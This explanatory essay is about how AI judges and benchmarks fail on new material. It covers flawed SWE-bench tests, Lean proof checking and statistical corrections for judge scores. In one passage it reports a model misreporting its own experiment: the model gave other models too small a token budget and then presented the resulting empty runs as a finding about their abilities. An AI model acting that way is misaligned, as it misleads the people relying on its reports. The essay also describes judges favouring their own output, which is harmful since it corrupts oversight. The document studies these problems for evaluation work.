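OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 of these problems, which an earlier model had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, or about 82 problems, which is 16% of the whole benchmark even if every problem outside the audit is sound. *SWE-bench Verified*, a page on the website of the research group Epoch AI, gives an earlier estimate of 5–10% and now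 labels the benchmark "Flawed".

The most common flaw, found in 35.5% of the audited problems, was a test that required one particular implementation. One test imported a function called `get_annotation`, a name that isn't in the problem description, so a working solution that used any other name failed. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description didn't specify. For example, one description covered a single bug, but the tests came from a fix for three.

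Such tests favour models that have seen the answers. If nobody could solve the 82 flawed problems from the description alone, the highest possible score without having seen the answers would be about 84%, and the best models had already reached 80.9%. OpenAI noticed that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that looked almost impossible. In one, the hidden tests required a parameter that the description didn't specify, and the model's written reasoning referred to a later version of the software that had introduced it. At this level, a higher score could result from better memory of the answers as easily as from better programming.

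Tests can also be too lenient. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found that software maintainers, who decide what goes into a project, would not have accepted many AI-written changes that had passed the SWE-bench tests. METR sent the maintainers only changes that had passed and counted the rest as failures, so it could find bad code that passed the tests but not good code that failed them. OpenAI's audit had the opposite limitation because it started from problems that a model kept failing.

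OpenAI first recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, and later withdrew the recommendation. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, the company estimates that about 30% of that benchmark's 731 tasks are broken. This audit also offers a comparison between AI reviewers and human experts:

1. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks as possibly broken.
2. AI agents that could run the code examined each flagged task several times, and a researcher made the final decision.
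3. Separately, five software engineers reviewed each flagged task.

The agents and the researcher found 200 broken tasks, while the engineers found 249. The two reviews differed most on tests that check too little and so let incomplete solutions pass. The engineers named this as the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark, and the agent-based review did so in 4.1%. The AI reviewers were useful but missed many of the flaws that make a model look better than it is. The two reviews weren't fully independent, because the engineers could consult the automated analysis after forming their own view. Neither group reviewed the 445 tasks that the filter had passed, so nobody knows how many of those are broken.

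Flaws like these extend beyond two coding benchmarks. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that three of the last four benchmarks on which Epoch AI had reached a verdict were flawed.

### Work that the staff graded by hand

Epoch AI has also tested models on its own work, in the Epoch Automation Reports. The first round had 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. Staff graded the results against the standards they apply to human colleagues (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). A score of 100% would mean a model could take over the task. The best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%.

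In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) reports that none of six newer models met the standard on any task. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tie on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. But on Epoch's own tasks GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Fable 5.2, a gap the index would not have predicted.

An index built from benchmarks mostly covers work that a program can grade. In the first round, Hong and colleagues found that the models did better on clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than on tasks that needed judgement. For example, GPT-6 Astra gave other models too small a token budget in a pilot experiment, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about those models' abilities. A grader that checked only whether the code ran and the report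 contained a result could easily have passed this report.

The 17-point gap comes from a small number of tasks at one organisation, and a different employer might care less about Epoch's style of graphics. Still, the gap is a reason not to treat equal benchmark scores as equal research ability.

Models can grade faster than people, but Hong also found that they preferred their own output to better human work. This *self-preference* matters most when there is no answer key to check their grades against.

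### Judges that share the author's mistakes

Using a different model as the judge removes the most direct form of self-preference, but the two models may still make the same mistakes. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber et al., 2025) measured how similar models are and whether similarity affects a judge's verdicts.

Two accurate models agree often simply because both are usually right, so a useful measure has to subtract the agreement we would expect anyway. For multiple-choice questions, theirs is

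$$\kappa_p=\frac{c_{\mathrm{obs}}-c_{\mathrm{exp}}}{1-c_{\mathrm{exp}}}$$

Here $c_{\mathrm{obs}}$ is the observed agreement. For each question, it is the probability that the two models would choose the same option if each drew at random from its own probabilities, and these values are then averaged over all questions. The expected agreement, for independent models, is

$$c_{\mathrm{exp}}=\bar p_1\bar p_2+(1-\bar p_1)(1-\bar p_2)\,\overline{\left(\frac{1}{m-1}\right)}$$

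where $\bar p_1$ and $\bar p_2$ are the average probabilities that the models give to the correct option, $m$ is the number of options, and the bar over the last term means an average over questions. The measure is 0 for models that agree no more than independent ones would, and it can't exceed 1.

Suppose two models each answer 80 of 100 five-option questions correctly, with full confidence in every answer. Independent models would agree on 65 questions, with 64 shared correct answers and 1 shared mistake. If these two agree on 86, with 74 shared correct answers and 12 shared mistakes, the measure is (0.86 − 0.65) / 0.35 = 0.6.

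If one of them judges the other by working out its own answer and accepting any answer that matches, it accepts 86 answers, of which 12 are wrong. An independent judge of equal accuracy would accept 65, of which 1 is wrong. It would also reject more correct answers (16 rather than 6), but its approval is much stronger evidence that an answer is right.

Goel and colleagues had nine language models judge answers from dozens of others to 8,707 MMLU-Pro questions, without reference answers. All nine gave higher scores to models that resembled them, and the correlation between score and similarity averaged 0.84. Some of this correlation is legitimate, because an accurate model tends to resemble an accurate judge. When the researchers controlled for accuracy, the correlations fell to between 0.35 and 0.65 but remained statistically significant. In one example, a large Qwen model judged 71% of a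 small Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a large Llama model's. On the multiple-choice version of the test, the small Qwen model had scored 41% and the Llama model 51%.

The researchers call this *affinity bias*, after interviewers' tendency to prefer candidates like themselves. The worked example suggests a simpler mechanism: a judge may miss an author's error because it makes the same error itself. The correlations can't distinguish between these explanations. The effect on anyone relying on the judge is much the same either way, and excluding the judge's own answers from a comparison isn't enough to prevent it.

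The problem may grow as models improve. Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each with models from other developers in its group. The more accurate models made more similar mistakes, and question difficulty explained little of the trend. The trend may not hold for today's frontier models, because all of the models tested date from early 2025 or before and multiple-choice questions are very different from research. It is still a concern, because people will depend most on AI judges for work that only the strongest models can follow.

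Running the same model several times doesn't provide independent judges either. On one question from the physics audit, GPT-5.6-Sol correctly worked out three factors, 48, 16 and 128, in all four attempts. It was supposed to give their sum, but each time it added their reciprocals.

### Why a proof checker has no domain to leave

A formal proof checker avoids most of these problems. The best known in current AI research is Lean, a programming language for writing mathematics so precisely that a computer can verify it. A check works like this:

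1. A person or an AI model writes the theorem as a formal statement, built from exact definitions.
2. A person or a model supplies a proof in the same language.
3. A small program at the core of Lean, called the *kernel*, checks that every step follows from the axioms, the definitions and earlier results. It accepts the proof only if all the steps do.

Unlike the step checkers described earlier, the kernel only applies fixed rules. It has no training distribution, so a proof can't be out of domain for it. The kernel checks a proof about newly defined objects by the same rules as one about ordinary arithmetic, whether a student or a new model wrote it.

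Optimising against the proof checker Lean also does much less harm than optimising against a reward model. If a model submits a million failed proofs and then one that passes, that one is still a proof unless it exploits a bug in Lean's kernel. Lean's designers keep the kernel small partly so that people can inspect it, and other programs can recheck the proof.

AI may have advanced faster in mathematics than in theoretical physics partly because a proof checker lets a system discard its own failures without waiting for a person. Chandra and colleagues list the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, among those that AI agents have solved, and OpenAI published a formal proof of the result. They know of no comparable breakthrough by autonomous agents in theoretical physics. Ansari and colleagues took the kind of agents that had worked on open problems in mathematics,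 tried them on several in physics, and didn't fully solve any. Neither study tested whether proof checkers explain the difference, and Chandra and colleagues put more weight on the difficulty of choosing good questions and changing direction when one proves too hard.

### What the formal statement leaves to people

Lean checks that a proof establishes the formal statement, but somebody still has to check that the statement matches what the author meant. In Lean, for example, subtraction on the natural numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on) never goes below zero, so 3 − 5 equals 0. Suppose a researcher wants to show that a company's income minus its costs is never negative, and writes both as natural numbers. Lean will accept a one-line proof because the formal statement is true for any income and costs, even though the claim the researcher cares about may be false.

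Contradictory assumptions can cause the same trouble, because nothing satisfies all of them and any conclusion follows. Lean also lets an author add new axioms or mark a gap in a proof with a placeholder. It can list every axiom and placeholder a proof depends on, so a careful reader should ask for that list.

Checking a statement is usually much less work than checking its proof. The formal statement of Fermat's Last Theorem fits on a line or two and uses only whole numbers and powers. For a result about fluids, the reader also has to check the definitions of a smooth solution and of finite energy, where a small mistake could make the problem far easier. If a model writes both the statement and the proof, optimisation pressure can return, because the search for something that passes can produce a statement that is easy to prove but differs from the intended one.

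OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts on 6 October 2026, and much of the checking remains to be done. The Xena Project, which promotes the use of Lean among mathematicians, reports in *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) that about 45% of them, or roughly 325, came with computer-checkable proof code. Readers of those manuscripts can concentrate on whether the code proves the theorem announced in the text, but somebody has to follow the argument itself in the other 400 or so. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day over a sign error, according to *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (Retraction Watch, 2026). A tired reader can miss a wrong sign, whereas Lean's kernel catches one easily if the formal definitions are right. The three withdrawals reflect only mistakes that came to light within a day, so they can't be used to calculate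 an error rate for the release.

### Rule, experiment or judgement

Besides formal proofs, a rule can check some other new claims that come with their own evidence. For example, anyone can check two proposed factors of a large number by multiplying them, without knowing how they were found. Many counterexamples can also be checked with an exact, established test, even when the answer is entirely new.

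Other claims need an experiment. Even an expert can't settle whether a new material, drug or training method works by reading the proposal, so someone has to try it. The result then provides the missing label. Such labels are often noisy and slow and expensive to obtain, and they are only as good as the experiment's set-up. Software falls between the two. The computer applies the tests by rule, but people choose them, and the SWE-bench audits show that they often choose badly.

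The remaining questions can only be answered by judgement, such as whether a problem is worth solving, an explanation is clear, or a result matters. Chandra and colleagues point out that physicists reach a calculation with a checkable answer only late in a project, after building a theory and finding a good question to ask about it. In their experience, which they couldn't quantify, AI agents that propose problems dwell on details that people find uninteresting. A frozen judge is probably least reliable on these questions, because later measurements may not correct its mistakes. Expert verdicts are the best available standard, although experts disagree and can be slow to recognise something new.

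Most research mixes all of these, so it often helps to split a piece of work into parts before deciding who or what should grade each one. In GPT-6 Astra's pilot experiment, a program could have counted the 22% of runs that returned no answer. Repeating those runs with a larger token budget would have shown whether the limit had caused the failures. An expert's time would have been best spent judging whether the experiment was worth running, which neither check could determine.

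## How to test a frozen judge on new data and correct its scores

The cases so far don't let us reliably predict how a particular judge will do on new material. Fine-tuned translation metrics lost most of their lead on biomedical text, while judges trained on older models' answers lost only a few points on newer ones. A developer therefore needs labels from the new domain to measure the judge's validity there. A few hundred are usually enough to reveal a serious failure, and the developer can also use them to correct the judge's average score, but they are seldom enough to tell which of two closely matched systems is better.

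### Drawing and labelling a sample

A basic test has five steps:

1. Define the target quality and the decision that depends on it. "Is this answer correct?" and "Would users prefer this answer?" need different labels.
2. Draw outputs at random from the new material, regardless of how the judge scores them. To compare systems, use the same prompts for each.
3. Have people label the outputs without seeing the judge's scores or the names of the systems. Some outputs should get two independent labels, with a rule agreed beforehand for settling differences.
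4. Run the judge on the same outputs, with the settings it will have in real use.
5. Measure rankings, levels and calibration separately.

The random draw is the step people most often skip. The safety audit described earlier labelled only responses that a classifier had flagged, and the physics audit mostly reviewed answers that the graders had rejected. Both found many mistakes, but neither could measure how many there were among the responses that had not been flagged or rejected. The number of prompts also matters, because answers to the same prompt tend to succeed or fail together. Two hundred answers to 20 prompts therefore carry less information than 200 answers to 200 prompts.

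If the judge is right on a share $a$ of $n$ labelled outputs, the 95% confidence interval for its accuracy is about $a \pm 1.96\sqrt{a(1-a)/n}$. With 200 labels and 80% accuracy, the margin is 5.5 percentage points, so the true accuracy is probably between 74.5% and 85.5%. Halving the margin takes four times as many labels. If the judge is known to have been 80% accurate in its old domain, a developer needs about 530 labels for an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 75%. A sample of 200 would easily detect a drop as large as that of some step checkers on olympiad problems, but it could miss the smaller losses in the shelf-life study.

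### What to measure

Accuracy alone can mislead. If 80% of the outputs are good, a judge that passes everything is 80% accurate. It is better to report *sensitivity*, the share of good outputs that the judge passes, and *specificity*, the share of bad outputs that it rejects. Each is calculated from only part of the sample. If 40 of the 200 outputs are bad, a measured specificity of 0.8 could be off by 12 points either way.

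The simplest way to measure whether the judge scores too high or too low overall is to subtract the average label from its average score. To check calibration, the developer groups the verdicts by stated confidence and compares each group's confidence with its accuracy. Small groups make calibration look worse than it is. With ten groups of 20 verdicts, even a perfectly calibrated judge that is right 80% of the time would show an average gap of about 7 points between confidence and accuracy, so three or four larger groups are more sensible.

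Testing whether a judge ranks systems correctly requires labels for several systems, because high agreement with people doesn't guarantee a correct order. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, show that a judge that agrees with the labels 85% of the time can still put a system's score 15 points too high or too low, so in the worst case it could reverse the order of two systems that are almost 30 points apart. Random errors do much less harm to rankings. In one of their tests, a simulated judge used the right label only 60% of the time and still ranked the models almost perfectly.

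A judge's errors can favour some systems over others just because the systems are better than the judge. Suppose a judge answers 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly and marks models against its own answers. Model A gets those 80 right plus 5 of the other 20, and Model B gets the 80 right plus 15 of the other 20, so their true scores are 85 and 95. But on the 20 questions the judge gets wrong, a model earns a mark only by giving the same wrong answer, so the judge gives A 95 and B 85. Dorner and colleagues prove that the ranking fully reverses whenever every model correctly answers all the questions that the judge answers correctly. Real models don't fully meet this condition. When the researchers used Llama 3 70B's answers, 79% of them correct, to mark ten leading models on a multiple-choice test, the ranking changed a great deal but did not fully reverse.

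### Correcting a pass rate

If a judge passes or fails each output, its pass rate $p$ mixes good outputs that it rightly passed with bad ones that it wrongly passed. With a true rate of good outputs $\theta$, sensitivity $q_1$ and specificity $q_0$,

$$p=\theta\,q_1+(1-\theta)(1-q_0)$$

Solving for the true rate gives the Rogan–Gladen correction, published in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test:

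$$\theta=\frac{p+q_0-1}{q_0+q_1-1}$$

Suppose a judge passes 60% of outputs, with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.8. The true pass rate is (0.6 + 0.8 − 1) / (0.8 + 0.9 − 1) = 0.4 / 0.7, or 57%. If specificity has fallen to 0.6 in the new domain, the same 60% implies a true pass rate of 0.2 / 0.5, or 40%. A developer who still used the old specificity would overstate the true pass rate by 17 percentage points and could not detect the error from the judge's output alone.

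The denominator, sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, is called Youden's $J$. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts carry no information. It determines how much a judge shrinks the differences between systems. If a judge has the same error rates on two systems and $J$ is 0.6, a true gap of 10 points between them appears as 6. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a judge with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7, which overrates systems whose true score is below 75% and underrates those above it.

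The correction can sometimes reveal that the judge's old error rates no longer hold. A judge with a specificity of 0.8 wrongly passes 20% of bad outputs, so it should pass at least about 20% of any large set. If it passes only 15%, the formula gives a negative rate, which is impossible, so the error rates must have changed. A plausible result is little evidence that the old rates still hold, as with the 57% and 40% above.

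### Reusing old error rates

Lee and colleagues point out that the correction still works if the share of good outputs changes, provided that the judge's error rates don't. But those rates can change with the model being judged, so it is risky to measure sensitivity and specificity once and reuse them for every new model. Qwen2.5-72B's specificity, for example, depended heavily on which model had written the mathematics solutions it was checking.

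Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tested the effect of reusing them anyway. Two judges, Mistral Large and Gemma 4 31B, marked responses from Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B to college-level questions whose correct answers are known. The table shows the estimated accuracy of Gemma 3 minus that of Qwen, in percentage points, with Mistral Large as the judge and 95% intervals in brackets. *PPI++* is a version of prediction-powered inference, which is described below.

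| Method | Mathematics | Biology |
|---|---|---|
| True difference | +0.3 | +4.8 |
| Raw judge scores | −4.6 (−7.8 to −1.6) | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) |
| Rogan–Gladen, error rates shared between models | −8.9 (−15.6 to −3.0) | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate error rates | −3.7 (−17.6 to +8.1) | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) |
| PPI++, separate labels for each model | −0.9 (−8.4 to +5.9) | +14.9 (+5.9 to +23.7) |

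In biology, Gemma 3 was better than Qwen, but with Mistral Large as the judge, the correction with shared error rates put Gemma 3 33 points behind, with an interval that made the result look certain. With Gemma 4 as the judge, the same method put it 22 points behind. The raw scores were also wrong, but by less. The correction divides by $J$, so a small $J$ magnifies any mismatch in the error rates, and Mistral Large's $J$ was only 0.09 on Gemma 3's biology answers, compared with 0.38 on Qwen's. Measuring the error rates separately for each model removed the false certainty, but the interval was then too wide to be useful.

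Fiedler recommends reporting $J$ for each model, and the difference in $J$ between models, before trusting any corrected comparison. Both figures clearly signalled a problem in biology but not in mathematics. There, the difference in $J$ was small enough to be chance, yet the comparison using the shared correction still found one model worse when the two were practically tied. Favourable diagnostics therefore don't justify reusing old error rates for close comparisons. Checking them also requires labels for every model, so reuse saves much less labelling.

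The study covers two small models and reports two subjects in detail, so it is too limited to estimate how often a reversal would happen. But it shows that a correction can make a wrong answer worse while making it look more certain.

### The transport test

Landesberg and Narayan also want to reuse a correction, but they test it on each new system first. They use numerical scores and proceed as follows:

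1. Label a sample of outputs from one base system.
2. Fit a curve $f$ that converts the judge's score $s$ into the expected label. The curve can take answer length into account, which helps with judges that overrate long answers.
3. For each new system, label a small random sample of $m$ outputs and compute the average gap between the labels $y_i$ and the corrected scores:

$$\bar e=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\big(y_i-f(s_i)\big)$$

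4. If the average gap is statistically indistinguishable from zero, reuse the curve. Otherwise, refit it with labels from the new system or stop reporting absolute levels for that system.

This tests whether the correction "transports" from one system to another. A correction can fail this test through response shift alone. In the experiment, the three systems that passed were fairly mild variations on the base model: the same model with a different random seed, a larger model from the same family, and the base model with new instructions. The deliberately unhelpful system failed by so much that almost any test would have caught it. A separate experiment found a subtler failure when GPT-4o-mini judged its own code. The corrected scores were 6.5 points too high, a statistically significant gap.

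Landesberg and Narayan recommend 50 to 200 labels per system. Passing with more labels rules out smaller errors. If individual gaps have a standard deviation of 20 points on a 100-point scale, 50 labels estimate the average gap to within 5.5 points and 200 labels to within 2.8. A system whose scores average 4 points too high could therefore pass with 50 labels.

The test also checks only the average error. Suppose the corrected scores are 10 points too high for long answers and 10 points too low for short ones, and the new system writes equal numbers of each. The errors cancel, so the test detects no problem, but they will stop cancelling once the system writes a larger share of long answers. Landesberg and Narayan suggest splitting the sample into ten groups by score and checking each one, which would catch some of these cases but needs more labels. They also advise repeating the test over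 time, since the relation between scores and labels can change.

With the same labels, their method gave intervals about one ninth as wide as those from the Rogan–Gladen correction, partly because it uses the whole score instead of a pass or a fail. But it did worse when the mix of good and bad outputs in the labelled sample differed from the mix in the test set. About 51% of the test cases were positive. When the labelled sample had 30% or 70% positives instead, its estimates were off by 14 points, while Rogan–Gladen's average error stayed below 1 point. So the older method may still be useful when it isn't possible to label a random sample.

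### Prediction-powered inference

If a developer has random labels from the new system itself, there is no need to assume anything about the judge's errors. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, combine a small labelled sample with a large set of machine predictions and still get valid confidence intervals, however bad the predictions are. For $n$ labelled outputs and $N$ unlabelled ones, a common form of the estimate is

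$$\hat\theta=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}y_i+\lambda\Big(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}s_j-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}s_i\Big)$$

The estimate starts from the average human label and adjusts for chance differences between the labelled sample and the rest. Suppose people mark 45% of 200 outputs as good. The judge passes 58% of those 200 and 60% of another 10,000 from the same system. The judge passes far too many outputs, but the excess is the same in both sets on average, so it cancels when we subtract one pass rate from the other. The remaining 2-point difference suggests that the labelled sample was slightly worse than the rest. With $\lambda=1$, the estimate is 45 + (60 − 58) = 47%.

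The weight $\lambda$ sets how much the estimate relies on the judge's scores, and at zero it uses the labels alone. *PPI++* (2023) shows how to choose the weight automatically, so that a useless judge gets a weight near zero and does little harm. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) uses the same estimator to compare automatic metrics by how much labelling they save, which is a more practical standard than correlation with human ratings.

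The margins below come from applying the standard formulas to the earlier example of a judge that passes 60% of outputs. All three methods use labels for the same 200 randomly chosen outputs, and the judge has scored so many other outputs that their sampling error is negligible.

| | Specificity 0.8 | Specificity 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| True rate of good outputs | 57% | 40% |
| Margin with 200 labels and no judge | ±6.9 points | ±6.8 points |
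| Margin with Rogan–Gladen | ±6.9 points | ±11.8 points |
| Margin with prediction-powered inference, best weight | ±4.9 points | ±5.9 points |

With fresh labels, the Rogan–Gladen correction is no better than ignoring the judge in the first case and much worse in the second. Its advantage is that it can reuse error rates someone has already measured, but reuse is least safe when the domain changes. For a single new system, prediction-powered inference is usually the better choice.

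This approach requires the labelled and unlabelled outputs to come from the same population, so labels for last year's model outputs can't replace labels for a sample of this year's. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) instead builds the judge's error rates into the estimate, with a version that lets them vary between kinds of output. This could help when a judge is good at some subjects and poor at others.

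### Why a judge can't save many labels at the frontier

Dorner and colleagues proved a limit on how many labels a judge can save, and it applies to the newest models. If the judge is no more accurate than the model it is judging, no unbiased method can cut the number of labels needed by more than half, even with unlimited judge scores.

Their argument starts from the correlation $\rho$ between the judge's verdicts and the true labels. They show that the best possible method makes each label worth at most $1/(1-\rho^2)$ labels. The rest of the argument shows that $\rho^2$ can't exceed one half. It is easiest to follow in their version for judges that give probabilities:

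1. Let $b$ be the share of the model's outputs that are good. The labels then have a variance of $b(1-b)$.
2. Replace each judge score with $r$, the actual share of outputs with that score that are good. This recalibration can only make the score more informative.
3. Among outputs with a given $r$, the labels still vary by $r(1-r)$. The average of this quantity is the variance that the judge leaves unexplained.
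4. If the judge picked "good" with probability $r$, it would disagree with the label with probability $2r(1-r)$. The unexplained variance is therefore half the judge's error rate.
5. If the judge errs at least as often as the model, its error rate is at least $1-b$. The unexplained share of the variance is then

$$1-\rho^2\;\ge\;\frac{(1-b)/2}{b(1-b)}=\frac{1}{2b}\;\ge\;\frac12$$

So the number of labels needed can fall by at most a factor of $2b$. For a model that is right 90% of the time, the factor is 1.8, so 500 labels could fall to about 280. For a model that is right 70% of the time, it is 1.4.

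The limit assumes that the labels are right-or-wrong and come from a random sample, that the method treats the judge as a black box, and that the judge is right at least half the time. Most importantly, it assumes that judging is about as hard as doing the task, since otherwise a judge could easily be more accurate than a model that is better at the task. The Hamiltonian cycles described earlier are an exception. If the judge makes half as many mistakes as the model, the limit rises from two to four. In the table above, the judge agrees with the labels 86% of the time on a model that is right 57% of the time, so the limit doesn't apply there.

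Savings were often smaller than the limit allows. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test, and MT-Bench, judges that gave plain verdicts doubled the value of a label only when leading models judged Llama 2 7B, a much weaker model. Using the judge's probabilities helped a little. Splitting MMLU by subject rarely helped much. When Claude judged the weaker GPT-4, a label's value more than doubled in only 6 of 57 subjects. These models date from 2024 or earlier, but the theorem applies to newer models too. A stronger judge changes the result only if it makes fewer mistakes than the model it judges, and there may be no such judge for the newest model.

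Landesberg and Narayan report a much larger saving, with costs 14 times lower than labelling everything. This doesn't contradict the theorem. They used 250 labels from one system to correct the scores of five, so most of the saving came from assuming that the correction also holds for the other systems. They also compared the cost with that of labelling all 25,000 or so outputs, which would give far more precise estimates. The 14-fold figure leaves out the labels needed to test whether the correction holds, which they expect to add 10–20% at first.

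### Warnings that need no labels

Several signals can suggest that a judge is outside its domain before anyone labels the new data. They take little effort to collect, but each measures something slightly different from whether the judge's verdicts are wrong.

A *novelty detector* measures how far an input lies from the training data. LeVine and colleagues' energy score was only a weak detector, but even a perfect one would not have helped much. Most of what their reward model had learned still applied to translated summaries, though these were unfamiliar, and it was wrong on about 34% of translated pairs and 28% of ordinary ones. In a mixture of 1,000 of each, a perfect detector would flag the 1,000 translated pairs, but the reward model would have judged about 657 of them correctly. The detector would therefore catch about 343 of the 620 wrong verdicts, or 55%, while flagging half the pairs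 at random would catch 50%.

The opposite case is worse, because a detector that uses only inputs cannot detect when a cue's meaning changes, as it did with length for the length judge.

*Disagreement* between judges points to places where the training data didn't determine the answer, such as the outside room in McKinney and colleagues' grid world. But judges that have learned the same misleading cue won't disagree about it, and the safety classifiers were sometimes almost unanimously wrong. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee, 2026) makes the same point about measurement in general. Several indicators may agree because they share a bias, so their agreement counts as evidence only if there is a good explanation of why they measure the intended property.

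A *second feature space* can reveal changes that the judge's own features miss. The best evidence comes from images, where CLIP distances exposed false improvements in FID and the six-encoder ratio extended the idea. When two feature spaces conflict, someone still has to look at the images to find out which is right.

The judge's confidence has worked better for sorting verdicts than as a probability. JudgeLM gained 7.8 points when Huang and colleagues sent its least confident half of cases to GPT-4. Sending a random half would be expected to add about 4.6 points, so choosing by confidence added roughly 3. This gain was measured on only a few benchmarks from around 2023.

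As a simple check, Landesberg and Narayan raise a warning when more than 5% of a new system's scores fall outside the range of scores in their labelled sample. Outside that range, the correction curve is flat and isn't based on any data. An unhelpful answer with a score within the range would not trigger this warning.

These signals are most useful for deciding which outputs should get extra labels, much as discrepancy competitions concentrate labels on disputed pairs. But labels chosen this way are not a random sample. One remedy is to weight each label by the inverse of its chance of selection. If a developer labels half of the flagged outputs and 5% of the others, each flagged label counts as 2 outputs and each of the others as 20. Unflagged outputs still need some chance of selection, or mistakes the judge makes with high confidence on familiar-looking outputs will never appear in the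 sample.

### Retrain, restrict or abandon

It helps to set the thresholds before seeing the results, because a developer who has already built a ranking on a judge will be tempted to accept that judge even if it performs poorly. Fiedler similarly advises making a weaker claim when the diagnostics for a correction look bad, rather than searching for the estimator that gives the most pleasing answer.

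Restricting a judge's use makes sense when it fails in one respect but is reliable in others. If it scores every system too high by about the same amount, it can still rank them, and the developer can correct the absolute scores or stop reporting them. If it fails only on certain subjects, people can grade those. The report should then state what share of the material the judge no longer grades, because the excluded part may be the most important.

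Retraining is worthwhile when new labels can supply what the judge lacks, as a thousand biomedical ratings did for COMET. The developer has to set some labels aside for testing, since the judge can't be tested on the labels it was trained on. Continued training on new answers sometimes helped only with familiar questions, which is a reason to test on new questions too. Scores from the retrained judge also aren't directly comparable with scores from the old one. Running both judges on the same outputs shows how much of any change in scores comes from switching judges.

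A developer should abandon a judge for a given purpose when its verdicts carry too little information to be worth correcting. Mistral Large's $J$ on Gemma 3's biology answers was so low that its interval included zero, and no formula can correct verdicts that carry no information. A slightly informative judge may not be worth using either. If $\rho^2$ is 0.1, the judge saves at most a tenth of the labels, and labelling alone is simpler and easier to explain.

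Judges that supply a training signal need the strictest checks because the policy keeps changing. A test on Monday's outputs may be a poor guide to the judge's accuracy on Friday's, so the developer needs fresh labels at intervals throughout training and a rule for stopping when the judge's scores rise but the labels don't improve. If those labels are too expensive to collect, it would be safer to use the judge only to choose among a few outputs, which puts much less optimization pressure on its scores.

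Mukundan and colleagues, who write about AI systems that make claims about people, add that when evidence for a claim fails, an institution may also have to reconsider decisions it has already made. For a frozen judge, that could mean re-grading a published leaderboard or checking a random sample of what the judge filtered out of a dataset.
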